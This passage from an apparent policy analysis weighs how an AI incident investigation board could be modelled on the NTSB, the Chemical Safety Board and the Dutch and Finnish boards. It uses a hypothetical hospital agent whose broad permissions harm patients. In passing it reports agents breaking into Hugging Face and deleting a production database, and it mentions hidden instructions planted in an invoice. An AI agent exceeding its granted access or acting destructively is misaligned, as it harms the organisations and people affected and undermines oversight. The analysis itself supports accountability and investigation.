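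In the hospital case, the parties would probably be the hospital group, the vendor, the developer, the cloud host, the bank, the utility and the medicine distributor. Separate groups could work on the payments, the building controls, patient care and the model. This alone would be a large improvement on separate inquiries, because the people who knew about the cancelled delivery would work with the people who could read the agent's plan.

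An obvious objection to the party system is that the parties have a stake in the result. Featherston and Sterman cite a 2000 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that the system works well enough in most cases. But it also found that the risk of lawsuits creates a conflict of interest that "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize" the integrity of an investigation. The two journalists also examined fatal aviation events from 2015 to 2023 and found that, in an average year, the NTSB sent nobody to the scene of at least 21.8% of them. It left that work to the FAA or others, even though the FAA's own conduct may have contributed to the event. Joe Sedor, a senior NTSB aviation official, told them that the agency keeps control of the investigation in such cases and does not delegate it.

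An AI board would probably depend on the parties even more. Many engineers outside Boeing understand how an aircraft door works, but few people outside a developer know how it trained a particular model or have the tools to study it. The developer's experts would also know which tests to suggest and which might embarrass their employer. The vendor would gain if investigators blamed the hospital group's permissions, and the hospital group would gain if they blamed the model. Each would therefore have a reason to check the other's evidence, which would partly protect the investigation, but the board would still need enough experts of its own to judge their arguments.

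After gathering the facts, each group writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy. The NTSB puts these reports in a docket, an online file that anyone can read. It sometimes also holds a hearing where witnesses testify under oath and only NTSB staff, board members and the parties may ask questions.

The parties take no part in the analysis. They can submit proposed findings, which go into the docket, but NTSB staff write the draft report. In major cases the board members then debate and vote on it at a public meeting, where the parties may not speak to them. The final report gives a "probable cause", which often includes several contributing factors, and makes recommendations to companies, regulators or governments. The NTSB aims to finish in 12 to 24 months.

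The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* notes that this includes the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. The NTSB tracks responses and campaigns for the changes it considers important, and in aviation the FAA can turn its recommendations into binding rules. An AI board could send advice about ward cooling to the utility's regulator and advice about hospital purchasing to health officials, but it would have no equivalent of the FAA for advice about how developers train models.

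### What the NTSB's legal powers would mean for an agent

Section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives most NTSB investigations priority over those of any other federal agency. Major marine accidents are an exception, since the Coast Guard usually leads those investigations. Other agencies can participate in an NTSB investigation but cannot help determine probable cause. They can still conduct their own investigations and question witnesses directly, and they and the NTSB must share appropriate information promptly.

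Under a similar rule in the hospital case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could still investigate the bank and the power market, but the board would have priority if another agency wanted the same server. State agencies would be a harder problem because the priority rule covers only the federal government, and the state health department has one of the strongest claims to investigate. For road accidents, Congress addressed this in 2024 by requiring the NTSB and state agencies to coordinate so that both get timely access to the information they need.

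The NTSB could not take the case unless Congress passed a new law. Its authority extends to "any other accident related to the transportation of individuals or property" if the accident is catastrophic or involves a recurring problem. Investigating a hospital's software on that basis would stretch that wording considerably, even though a cancelled delivery of antibiotics involves the transportation of property.

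The priority rule has an exception for suspected crimes. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give up its priority to the FBI, but it can continue its own investigation. Congress added this exception in 2000, four years after TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island. The FBI had investigated that explosion as a possible crime for 16 months and found no evidence of one.

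An agent's deliberate act should not trigger the exception on its own, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. In the hospital case, the FBI would have no intentional criminal act to investigate without evidence that a person intended to deceive the utility. The same applies to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, although prosecutors could still ask whether anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in or committed another offence.

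But investigators might not know this at the start. If a supplier had hidden instructions in an invoice, there would be a human attacker and the exception would apply. The law requires only that a crime "may" have caused the accident, so an Attorney General could reasonably give the FBI priority for the first few weeks of many agent cases, when logs are most likely to disappear. The statute partly addresses this by requiring the NTSB to help preserve evidence when a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime. A law for an AI board could go further and require that the board and the FBI both receive a copy of the logs immediately, whichever has priority. It could also state that an agent's own decisions do not count as evidence of criminal intent.

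Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages over anything the report mentions. Courts enforce this strictly. In a helicopter case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

Federal regulations narrow the bar by distinguishing the board's accident report, which contains its conclusions, from the investigators' factual reports. The families of the two patients could not show a jury the board's finding that the agent's permissions were too broad, but they could probably use the factual record of what the agent did and hire an expert to reach the same conclusion independently. The provision also mentions only civil actions for damages, so it would not obviously stop a regulator from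 acting on the report. There is a larger dispute over whether investigators should be kept apart from questions of blame at all.

Section 1114 of the U.S. Code bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice or video recordings to the public. But the NTSB must publish the parts of a transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the factual reports go into the docket. Similar limits apply to recordings from trains and road vehicles. A court can order access to a recording only after a judge has reviewed it privately and decided that a fair trial requires access. The recording then stays confidential.

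An agent's closest equivalent to a cockpit recording is its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The usual reasons for protecting cockpit recordings are that pilots may speak less freely if they expect their last words to be on the news, and that their families have an interest in privacy. These reasons do not apply very well to a model, which has no family. But an agent's log could contain patients' details, private messages from hospital staff and the vendor's confidential instructions, so the NTSB's compromise of publishing what is relevant and withholding the rest would still be sensible.

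Developers would be more likely to rely on the rules about trade secrets. The NTSB can share a trade secret with another federal agency, a congressional committee responsible for the subject, or a court that agrees to protect it. It can also disclose one to the public to protect health and safety, usually after giving the owner a chance to comment. An AI board would need this power of public disclosure, since explaining the hospital case might require describing how the developer trained its model to meet numerical targets.

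The penalties for refusing to cooperate would need to change. In aviation cases, the maximum civil penalty under the U.S. Code is $1,000 for each day a violation continues, a negligible sum for a large AI company. Knowingly removing, concealing or withholding part of a crashed aircraft or the property on board is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A law for an AI board would have to extend this offense to cover logs, model versions and configuration files.

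### The Uber test car in Tempe

The NTSB has already investigated a death involving autonomous software. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's actions almost moment by moment.

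| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | The car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | The system predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | The system predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | The system again predicted no conflict |
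| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | The system recognised an emergency but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected her in time but never correctly predicted her path, because the system discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it switched from "vehicle" to "unknown object" or "bicycle", it began tracking her again as if she had just appeared. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

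Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or let the operator take over. After that, the system would brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, rather than use its full permitted braking to make the impact less severe.

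The NTSB investigators then examined why so much depended on the operator. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. Because these independent records contradicted her account, the investigators did not have to decide whether it sounded plausible. Investigators of an AI agent would likewise need to check its explanation of its own behaviour against independent records.

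Several of Uber's choices had left the operator as the main safeguard. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the footage, and it had no safety division. It had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off while the self-driving system was active, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

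The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against complacency among them, and it attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

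This is strong evidence that a safety board can reconstruct an automated system's decisions and connect them to choices the company made months earlier. In the hospital case, investigators would ask similar questions, such as why one agent could both postpone payments and sell the hospitals' electricity load, and whether anyone at the vendor had tested that combination. The NTSB routinely asks questions of this kind, which a sector regulator might never ask.

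The investigation also shows how much the NTSB relied on the parties, which included Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department. Uber supplied the driving data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Volvo assumed in its simulation that its sensors would work perfectly, which favoured the company. The investigators could check some of this evidence. They compared Uber's data on the car's movements with separate recordings from Volvo's equipment and found them consistent, and they attended a police test of how far away a driver could have seen a pedestrian. The NTSB criticised Uber and Arizona even though they were parties.

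However, Tempe was easier to investigate than the hospital case for two reasons. One company had built the self-driving system, chosen the route, employed the operator and kept most of the records. The system also stored its decisions in a form that engineers could read directly, with a label and a predicted path for each object. A language model may not leave such a clear record of why it chose one action over another, so the success in Tempe is weaker evidence that investigators could explain a language model's actions.

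### Software that changes faster than the investigation

The NTSB took 20 months to publish the Tempe report. A delay that long is tolerable in aviation because airlines fly the same designs for decades, and a finding about one aircraft may protect passengers on thousands of others. Many companies similarly build AI agents on a few leading models. If the hospital's agent failed because its model gave too much weight to numerical targets, other agents using that model could make the same mistake. But the developer might have replaced the model several times before a report came out.

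The Tempe crash suggests this objection is weaker than it first appears. The NTSB discussed safety problems with Uber during the investigation, and by December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and had removed the delay before braking. It had also gone back to two people in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

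The report's six formal recommendations were for Uber to finish setting up a safety management system and for federal and state authorities to examine companies' safety plans for tests on public roads. None concerned the faulty code. Such advice stays useful longer than advice about one version of a program. In the hospital case, the lasting recommendations might cover who approves an agent's permissions and how a utility checks that a promised reduction is safe. An AI board would still need to publish urgent findings about a model within weeks, well before it had agreed on a probable cause.

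In two of its recommendations, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit safety self-assessments and then to evaluate them. The NTSB requested a reply within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied in March, but it did not then make the self-assessments mandatory. A board can therefore explain a death convincingly and still have little effect on what a regulator does.

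### Proposals for an AI safety board

The idea of copying the NTSB for AI is several years old. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make evidence-based safety recommendations. At the time, they could find only two databases actively collecting AI incidents in general. Both relied on the public to submit media reports, and their different definitions of harm made their records hard to compare.

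Dixon and Frase treated the agency as one part of a larger system, in which companies would have to report some incidents and anyone could report others. Parts of that system now exist, including the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York, but Congress has not created the investigating agency. This seems like the wrong place to stop, because officials can learn from reports that agents keep failing in similar ways without learning why.

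In March 2026, Aspen Policy Academy fellow Michelle Sipics proposed a more modest framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can exempt companies from certain state rules while they test AI products under supervision. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, the office lacks a clear process for responding when one of those products fails. Sipics would have officials, developers and industry experts investigate together to find root causes rather than enforce rules. Companies in the programme would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

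This plan is attractive because it needs very little new law. Companies want the exemptions, so the state can ask for cooperation in return. It would help less in the hospital case, because the hospital group and its vendor would probably have no reason to join the programme, and neither the bank nor the utility would have signed the pledge. The framework also covers incidents in which AI causes direct harm, but the agent harmed patients through another company's billing software. And the office that admitted a company to the programme would help investigate that company's failures. Congress ended a similar arrangement when it took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

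Michael Hsu, who led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until early 2025, proposed a gradual approach in *9 seconds* (2026), an essay he wrote after an agent deleted a company's production database. AI companies would first adopt common practices for accident reports. Sector regulators would then expect firms to commission independent reviews of severe incidents, and formal investigating bodies could follow later. Hsu argues from his experience as a regulator that investigators who set out to assign blame tend to miss the wider causes and become vulnerable to political pressure.

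Hsu also produced a trial report on the deletion with the help of two AI models. It concluded that the agent had exposed existing weaknesses, including a credential with far too much authority, and had turned them into a disaster within seconds. The report is a useful example of the style and, like the Tempe findings, covers more than the final mistake. But Hsu had only public sources, and he describes the findings as provisional because he had no power to demand records. Two of the companies involved had published a good deal about what happened, whereas in the hospital case the only public records might be two death notices.

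His middle step would also face the same limits as existing regulators, since a reviewer hired by the bank would have no right to see the hospital group's logs. Gradual steps could develop useful methods and train people, but investigations would still need a body with legal access to every company in the chain.

### How many incidents a board could handle

The NTSB is small, with about 430 employees in 2024, roughly 120 of them in its aviation office. Congress authorised $738 million for it over five years. One of its web pages puts its annual caseload at about 1,200 aviation cases and 60 others, while another puts it at about 2,000 and 500. On either count, aviation cases far outnumber the aviation staff, which helps explain why the agency relies so heavily on the parties.

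AI agents could produce far more incidents than aircraft do, so an AI board required to investigate every one, as the NTSB must in civil aviation, would fail almost immediately. The NTSB's approach to roads is a better model. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and the NTSB investigates a few crashes from which it might learn something new. Serious agent incidents may be a small share of the total. Anthropic found only four serious intrusions when it searched its own transcripts, so the search probably took much more work than investigating them.

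Featherston and Sterman found that the NTSB's criteria for sending staff to a crash include the likely media attention and whether anyone well known was on board. This is defensible because public confidence is part of the agency's job. But an AI board that chose cases by their publicity would investigate spectacular failures at famous companies and could easily miss the hospital case, which might first appear as a local story about overheated wards. It would do better to give extra weight to incidents that cross sectors, because nobody else is likely to explain them.

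### Whether board members would be independent

A board also needs members who can criticise powerful people. The President appoints the NTSB's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing them. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and Brown challenged the decision in court.

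After the removal, the remaining members still criticised the government in the NTSB's most prominent case. In January 2026 they concluded that the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach had helped cause the collision near Washington a year earlier, which killed 67 people. But the removal showed that a statutory list of grounds for dismissal may not keep a member in office, and members who know this could become more cautious without anyone noticing.

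The pressure on an AI board would probably be greater. The White House has strong views about AI policy, the leading developers are among the country's most valuable companies, and federal agencies increasingly use their products. Many of the people qualified to serve would have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the clearest cases, but strict rules would also exclude many of the people who understand how the models work. Drawing some members from medicine, banking and electricity would ease this problem, and their expertise would also help in a case like the hospital's.

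## The Chemical Safety Board and boards that cross sectors

The NTSB covers several kinds of transport, but it would need a new law to investigate a hospital's software. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a closer precedent for a board that works across industries. Congress authorized it to investigate one type of event, the accidental release of a dangerous substance, whether that happens at a refinery, a paper mill or a food factory. The Netherlands and Finland have gone further, with general safety boards that have investigated digital security failures.

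### How the Chemical Safety Board differs from the NTSB

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB, but the board did not begin work until 1998. Its powers come from section 7412(r)(6) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, which Reavley (2014) quotes in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, an appeals court ruling on how far those powers extend. The board investigates accidental releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, whatever the site produces. The law defines such a release as an unanticipated emission of a hazardous substance into the outside air from a "stationary source", such as a building or a piece of equipment.

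Two recent cases show the range of industries the CSB covers. In September 2026 it published its report on an explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports that someone had opened valves by mistake, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and ignited, causing about $95 million in damage. The board is also leading the investigation at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, where a chemical tank ruptured in May 2026 and killed 11 people (OPB, 2026). *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (WCPO, 2026) reports that an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier. A paper specialist would know more about pulp than the CSB does, but the CSB can compare this failure with similar ones in other industries, such as a refinery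 that keeps using a tank an inspector has condemned.

The board is small, with a few dozen staff and a budget of about $14 million, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. Companies report about a hundred qualifying releases a year, and the CSB fully investigates only a handful. Since 1998 it has sent teams to more than 170 incidents and made about 1,000 recommendations.

The CSB legally has less freedom to choose its cases than these numbers suggest. The 1990 law forbids it to "forego an investigation" when a release kills or seriously injures members of the general public, or could have caused substantial damage or several casualties among them, but in practice the board still has to choose which cases to investigate. This is another reason not to require an AI board to investigate every incident, because each one it declined would look like a breach of its duties.

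The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often investigate the same accidents as the CSB, and both can punish companies. The CSB issues no citations (American Society of Safety Professionals, *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding*, 2026). The law requires it to sign an agreement with OSHA to limit duplication, and another that makes the NTSB the lead agency for transport-related releases. OSHA generally has six months to issue a citation, while the CSB's Monaca report took 15, so companies often learn their penalty well before the board publishes its account of the cause.

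These inquiries can interfere with each other. In November, the Longview mill's owner was still dismantling the tank and preserving evidence ahead of a state safety deadline, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). Making a site safe can destroy evidence of what happened there, just as restoring a server can. But the basic division of labour would suit the hospital case quite well. The state health department and the bank's supervisor could still punish the companies they regulate, while a board modelled on the CSB explained why one agent had caused trouble for both.

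The CSB's advice can stall in the same way as the NTSB's. The 1990 law requires the EPA and the Labor Department to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days, but it does not require them to accept the recommendations. In November 2026 the board renewed a warning about equipment that lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. It had linked the lack of this equipment to three disasters in 2019. Its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA about the equipment had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

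### The fight over the Deepwater Horizon

A board that investigates one type of event needs a definition of that event, and a company can challenge the definition in court. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting the largest oil spill in American history. The CSB sent the rig's owner, Transocean, five subpoenas for written answers and documents, including records of the company's internal investigation. Transocean did not fully comply, and the Justice Department asked a court to enforce the subpoenas.

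Transocean argued that a floating rig was a vessel and so could not be a stationary source. It also relied on a clause that bars the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". In September 2014, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled two to one for the CSB.

Judge Reavley wrote for the majority that the law's own definition of a stationary source did not exclude vessels. The rig had used thrusters to hold its position over the well for about two months, and 5,000 feet of pipe connected it to the wellhead, so the drilling installation as a whole was stationary.

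The second argument depended partly on the comma before "which" in the statute. Transocean read the words after the comma as describing marine oil spills in general, which would have barred the CSB from investigating any of them. The majority read "which" as "that", so the clause excluded only spills that the NTSB could investigate. The NTSB could not investigate this one, because the rig had been drilling and was not transporting anything. The majority also accepted that the CSB was investigating the gas leak and explosion, which came before the spill.

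Judge Jones, dissenting, thought it was plainly wrong to call the rig stationary, since a rig on thrusters moves constantly. Her stronger argument was that the same drilling errors had released both the gas and the oil, so the CSB could not really investigate one without the other. It had also demanded everything Transocean had given to the other agencies. She counted at least 17 other investigations, including major ones by a presidential commission and the Coast Guard, and saw no shortage of scrutiny.

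This complaint has some merit, but an extra investigator can be worth having if it asks a different question. The 18th investigation was not redundant, because in 2014 the CSB reported that the drill pipe had buckled inside the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, in a way that earlier inquiries had not identified.

The delay did more damage than the legal uncertainty. The CSB had served its subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, according to *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (Moure-Eraso, 2014), and it published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion. Investigators could still examine the blowout preventer because it was a very large piece of steel, but an agent's activity logs might last only a few weeks.

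In the hospital case, the vendor could easily raise similar objections. It could argue that the distributor's billing software had cancelled the antibiotics, so no AI agent had caused the harm, or that the postponed payments were a matter for the bank's supervisor. Even if the vendor eventually lost, the logs could be gone by then. A law for an AI board should therefore require companies to preserve evidence as soon as the board asks for it, even while they contest its authority.

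The law should also avoid a clause like the one on oil spills, which made the CSB's authority depend on whether another agency had authority. The NTSB's priority rule is better drafted because it leaves other agencies free to investigate. If Congress barred an AI board from investigating any "cybersecurity incident" that another agency could investigate, companies would have a strong incentive to label their incidents that way.

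### Attempts to close the board

The White House proposed in its fiscal year 2026 budget to shut down the CSB by eliminating its funding, and expected the closure to begin before fiscal year 2025 ended, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration* reported that the administration argued the board "duplicates substantial capabilities" at the EPA and OSHA.

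The president could not close the board alone. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that the board exists by statute, so the administration could only repeat its 2017 request that Congress stop funding it. The chemical industry did not support the idea. The American Chemistry Council, its main trade association, called the board's reports a "valuable resource", according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog*. The Chlorine Institute told The Spokesman-Review that it wanted full funding for the CSB "or a comparable alternative".

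The House proposed about $8.2 million for the CSB and the Senate about $14.4 million, according to the engineers' society NSPE. The board then went through a 43-day government shutdown and a period of temporary funding before Congress approved about $14 million in January 2026 for the rest of the fiscal year. By the time the Longview tank failed in May, the White House had proposed another budget without money for the board, and OPB warned that funding could run out before the investigation was finished. The CSB was still operating in late 2026, issuing a report in September and a warning in November.

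A board created by statute is harder to close than one that a president can dissolve, and support from the industry it investigates also helps protect it. Chemical companies have reason to support the CSB because it lets them learn from a competitor's explosion without suffering one themselves, and it cannot fine them. AI developers might come to value an investigator for the same reasons, but they have no experience of one yet, so a new board could not count on their support in its first budget dispute.

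A board can also exist in law but lack the members, money or staff it needs. The CSB is supposed to have five members, but from May 2020 until early 2022 it had one. Investigations that take more than a year need money from at least two annual budgets, and a specialist who expects the agency to close may reasonably look for another job. Losing specialists would be a serious problem for an AI board, whose staff could probably earn several times as much at a developer. Congress could fund the board for several years at a time or charge developers a levy, although a levy would give developers another reason to dispute the board's budget.

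The White House could also easily argue that an AI board duplicates existing agencies, since many more agencies are involved than in chemical safety. The best reply would be to point to the agent's plan in the hospital case, which none of those agencies is responsible for investigating.

### The Dutch investigation of Citrix software

The Dutch Safety Board can open an investigation into almost any serious incident, and it must investigate some, including certain aviation accidents. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents and testimony, and Dutch law largely keeps what people tell them out of court. The board's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2021* (2023), covers flights over conflict zones, fires in livestock barns, a fatal fire in a block of flats and weaknesses in software.

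The software came from Citrix, an American company whose products let employees use their employer's systems remotely. On 17 December 2019, Citrix announced a serious vulnerability and offered a temporary fix. Attackers broke into many organisations before those organisations applied the fix, according to HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021). The board published its report, *Vulnerable through software*, two years later. Its chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, concluded that the Netherlands had no national structure that could warn all potential victims in time.

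This was partly a problem of legal mandates. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre mainly served central government and providers of vital services, so it could know that another organisation was exposed but have no clear right to warn it. Volunteers warned some of those organisations. Here, as in the hospital case, a regulator responsible for one industry could easily have missed the problem, because each part of the system was more or less doing its own job.

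In *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security*, the Dutch Safety Board recommended giving one government official and a central service the power to oversee digital security and intervene, much as the finance ministry oversees public spending. It also wanted larger companies to be legally accountable for how they manage digital security.

The board had much less power over the supplier. Citrix had its headquarters in Florida, where Dutch investigators could request records of how the company wrote and tested its code but could not compel anyone to provide them. The board also approached BSA, the trade association for large software companies. BSA (2022) supported the investigation's aim but pointed out that Citrix had not been a member during the incidents or the investigation, and BSA was able to contribute only after the board had finished a draft. An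 investigator in a small country would have similar difficulty with an American AI developer unless the country had an agreement with the United States or the developer chose to help.

Dutch ministers have six months to respond to the board's recommendations. A day before the deadline, they asked for more time in the *Brief inzake het verzoek tot uitstel van de reactie* (2022). The government later changed the law so that the cyber security centre could share warnings more widely, and it began merging its separate warning services.

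Another Citrix flaw tested the new arrangements in July 2025, when the Dutch prosecution service disconnected its systems after a suspected intrusion. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the centre had issued warnings in June and early July and that the justice ministry had installed the patches Citrix recommended, but that they had not fully removed the flaw. The warnings had therefore reached at least this victim, and the remaining problem was in the product, over which the Dutch board had the least influence.

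### Finland's investigation of the Helsinki breach

On 30 April 2024 the City of Helsinki discovered that someone had broken into the network of its education division. The attacker had entered through a remote access server with a known flaw that the city had not fixed. The attacker gained access to the usernames and email addresses of all city staff, and to the personal identity numbers and addresses of pupils, guardians and education staff, according to the City of Helsinki's *Investigation into Helsinki Education Division data breach proceeds*.

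Finland's Safety Investigation Authority (Otkes) could not open its own investigation into the break-in. Its law covers accidents and dangerous situations, and only the government can order an inquiry into another kind of "exceptional event". The government ordered one in July 2024. NCSC-FI, the national cyber security centre, said this was the first such inquiry in Finland into a major cyber incident. The police investigated the break-in separately as a crime.

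The report came out in June 2025. MTV Uutiset reported that the breach had affected about 300,000 people, up from the earlier public estimate of more than 100,000, and that the city could have detected the attacker's preparations weeks earlier. The lead investigator, Hanna Tiirinki, said the team had not examined guilt. Because the city had left a known flaw unfixed, the investigators could learn a lot from the city's records and staff, and the manufacturer's files mattered less than in the Citrix case.

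The team's four recommendations covered communication guidelines, the coordination and monitoring of data management, guidance on that work, and the public sector's ability to find and fix security gaps. Helsinki started a project to clarify who was responsible for security, according to the City of Helsinki's *Safety Investigation Authority of Finland finishes investigation report on Helsinki data breach* (2025). The city also said that the recommendations matched work already under way, so it is hard to tell how much changed because of the report.

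The inquiry had a clearer effect on plans for the investigators' powers. The Finnish government's bill to amend the safety investigation law, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi turvallisuustutkintalain ja kyberturvallisuuslain 17 §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), would let Otkes open its own inquiries into very serious cyber incidents from January 2027. The government argued that waiting for a cabinet decision was slow and could weaken an investigation.

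The bill covers incidents with exceptionally serious or widespread effects on essential services, including health care, medicine supplies, energy and payments. The incident does not have to involve an attacker. One of the government's examples is a faulty software update that makes a water treatment plant use the wrong dose of chemicals.

Several of the bill's details would be useful in a law on AI agents:

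- Regulators, including the financial supervisor, would have to tell Otkes about incidents that seem to qualify.
- Investigators could inspect systems and software, and obtain necessary information from regulators' files, police files and the contractors that handle an organisation's cyber security.
- They would have to let emergency responders stabilise the situation before starting, and avoid endangering vital services.
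- If the final report took more than 12 months, Otkes would have to publish an interim one.

Interviews would become voluntary, which is a weakness if the only person who understands a system declines to speak. The government defended the change by citing practical experience and international practice in safety investigations.

### Whether to organise a board by hazard

Digi- ja väestötietovirasto (2025), Finland's digital services agency, supported the plan's aim of learning from serious cyber incidents but thought Otkes, a general board, was the wrong body to investigate them. It argued that Otkes lacked established cyber expertise and would struggle to stay ready for rare, technically difficult cases. It said the few available specialists might be busy, some contractors were foreign, and a police investigation would often be enough. The agency also worried that a public report could reveal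 weaknesses to hostile states.

Most of the organisations that commented were in favour, but many wanted clearer limits. Valtioneuvoston kanslia (2025), the Prime Minister's Office, supported the wider remit but asked for more detail on how agencies would divide the work. On expertise, the government said that such cases would be rare and that Otkes would work with the police and the cyber security centre. It offered no extra money. This is reasonable for one breach every few years, but it would not work for AI agents if serious incidents became common.

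The Helsinki recommendations partly support the agency's criticism. They mostly concern management and communication, which a good generalist can investigate in almost any organisation. In the hospital case, a similar team could probably establish that nobody had reviewed the agent's permissions, but it would have more trouble explaining why the model counted ward cooling as spare load.

A board organised by hazard can build that kind of depth. The CSB's investigators know how tanks, valves and flammable gases fail, so they do not need to be experts in paper or plastics. An AI board could likewise hire permanent staff who understand models and bring in sector experts for each case, since an independent pharmacist is much easier to find than an independent expert on a frontier model.

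The disadvantage is the boundary problem that Transocean exploited. A general board has fewer definitions to defend, as the hospital case shows.

| Board | Who decides to investigate | Could it take the hospital case? |
|---|---|---|
| US Chemical Safety Board | The board | No, because no hazardous substance escaped |
| Dutch Safety Board | The board | Probably, if it thought the case important enough |
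| Finland's Otkes, without the 2026 bill | The government, for an "exceptional event" | Probably only on the government's orders |
| Finland's Otkes, under the 2026 bill | The board, for a very serious cyber incident | Perhaps, but two deaths and a five-megawatt shortfall may be too small |

Under the bill, people could also dispute whether an agent with valid credentials had caused a cyber incident at all. Congress could reduce this problem by basing an AI board's remit on the agent's involvement, whether its actions caused the harm directly or through another company's system. The board could then start investigating before the exact cause was settled. With a remit that broad, the board would also need to be free in practice to decline most cases, as the CSB is.

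## Review boards and task forces formed for one incident

A task force is a temporary group drawn from several agencies that disbands once it has dealt with the event. It needs much less than a permanent board, which requires a statute, an annual budget and members who can keep their jobs. For the hospital case, the White House and a state governor might bring together a bank examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a market investigator from FERC, inspectors from the state health department and utility commission, and a specialist in AI models from NIST.

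The main attraction of a task force formed for one incident is speed. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, quotes Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, who asked at a December hearing how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. The same doubt applies to a new agency. A president can announce a task force in a day because its members already have salaries, offices and staff. When they finish, they return to their old jobs, and nobody has to defend the task force's budget every year.

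The members also bring their own legal powers. The OCC could demand the bank's records, FERC could subpoena documents about the power commitment, and the health department could read the patients' charts. Together they could examine most steps of the hospital case.

However, none of the five agencies regulates the vendor or the developer, who may hold the only record of the agent's plan. The Federal Trade Commission would be a valuable sixth member because it can demand documents from companies in most industries, but it would need to suspect an unfair or deceptive practice. The members might also struggle to share what they collected. Bank supervisors treat examination material as confidential, and privacy law protects patients' records, so the team would need agreements before a hospital inspector could read the bank's file. Negotiating these agreements could use up some of the time that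 a temporary team is meant to save.

### The blackout of August 2003

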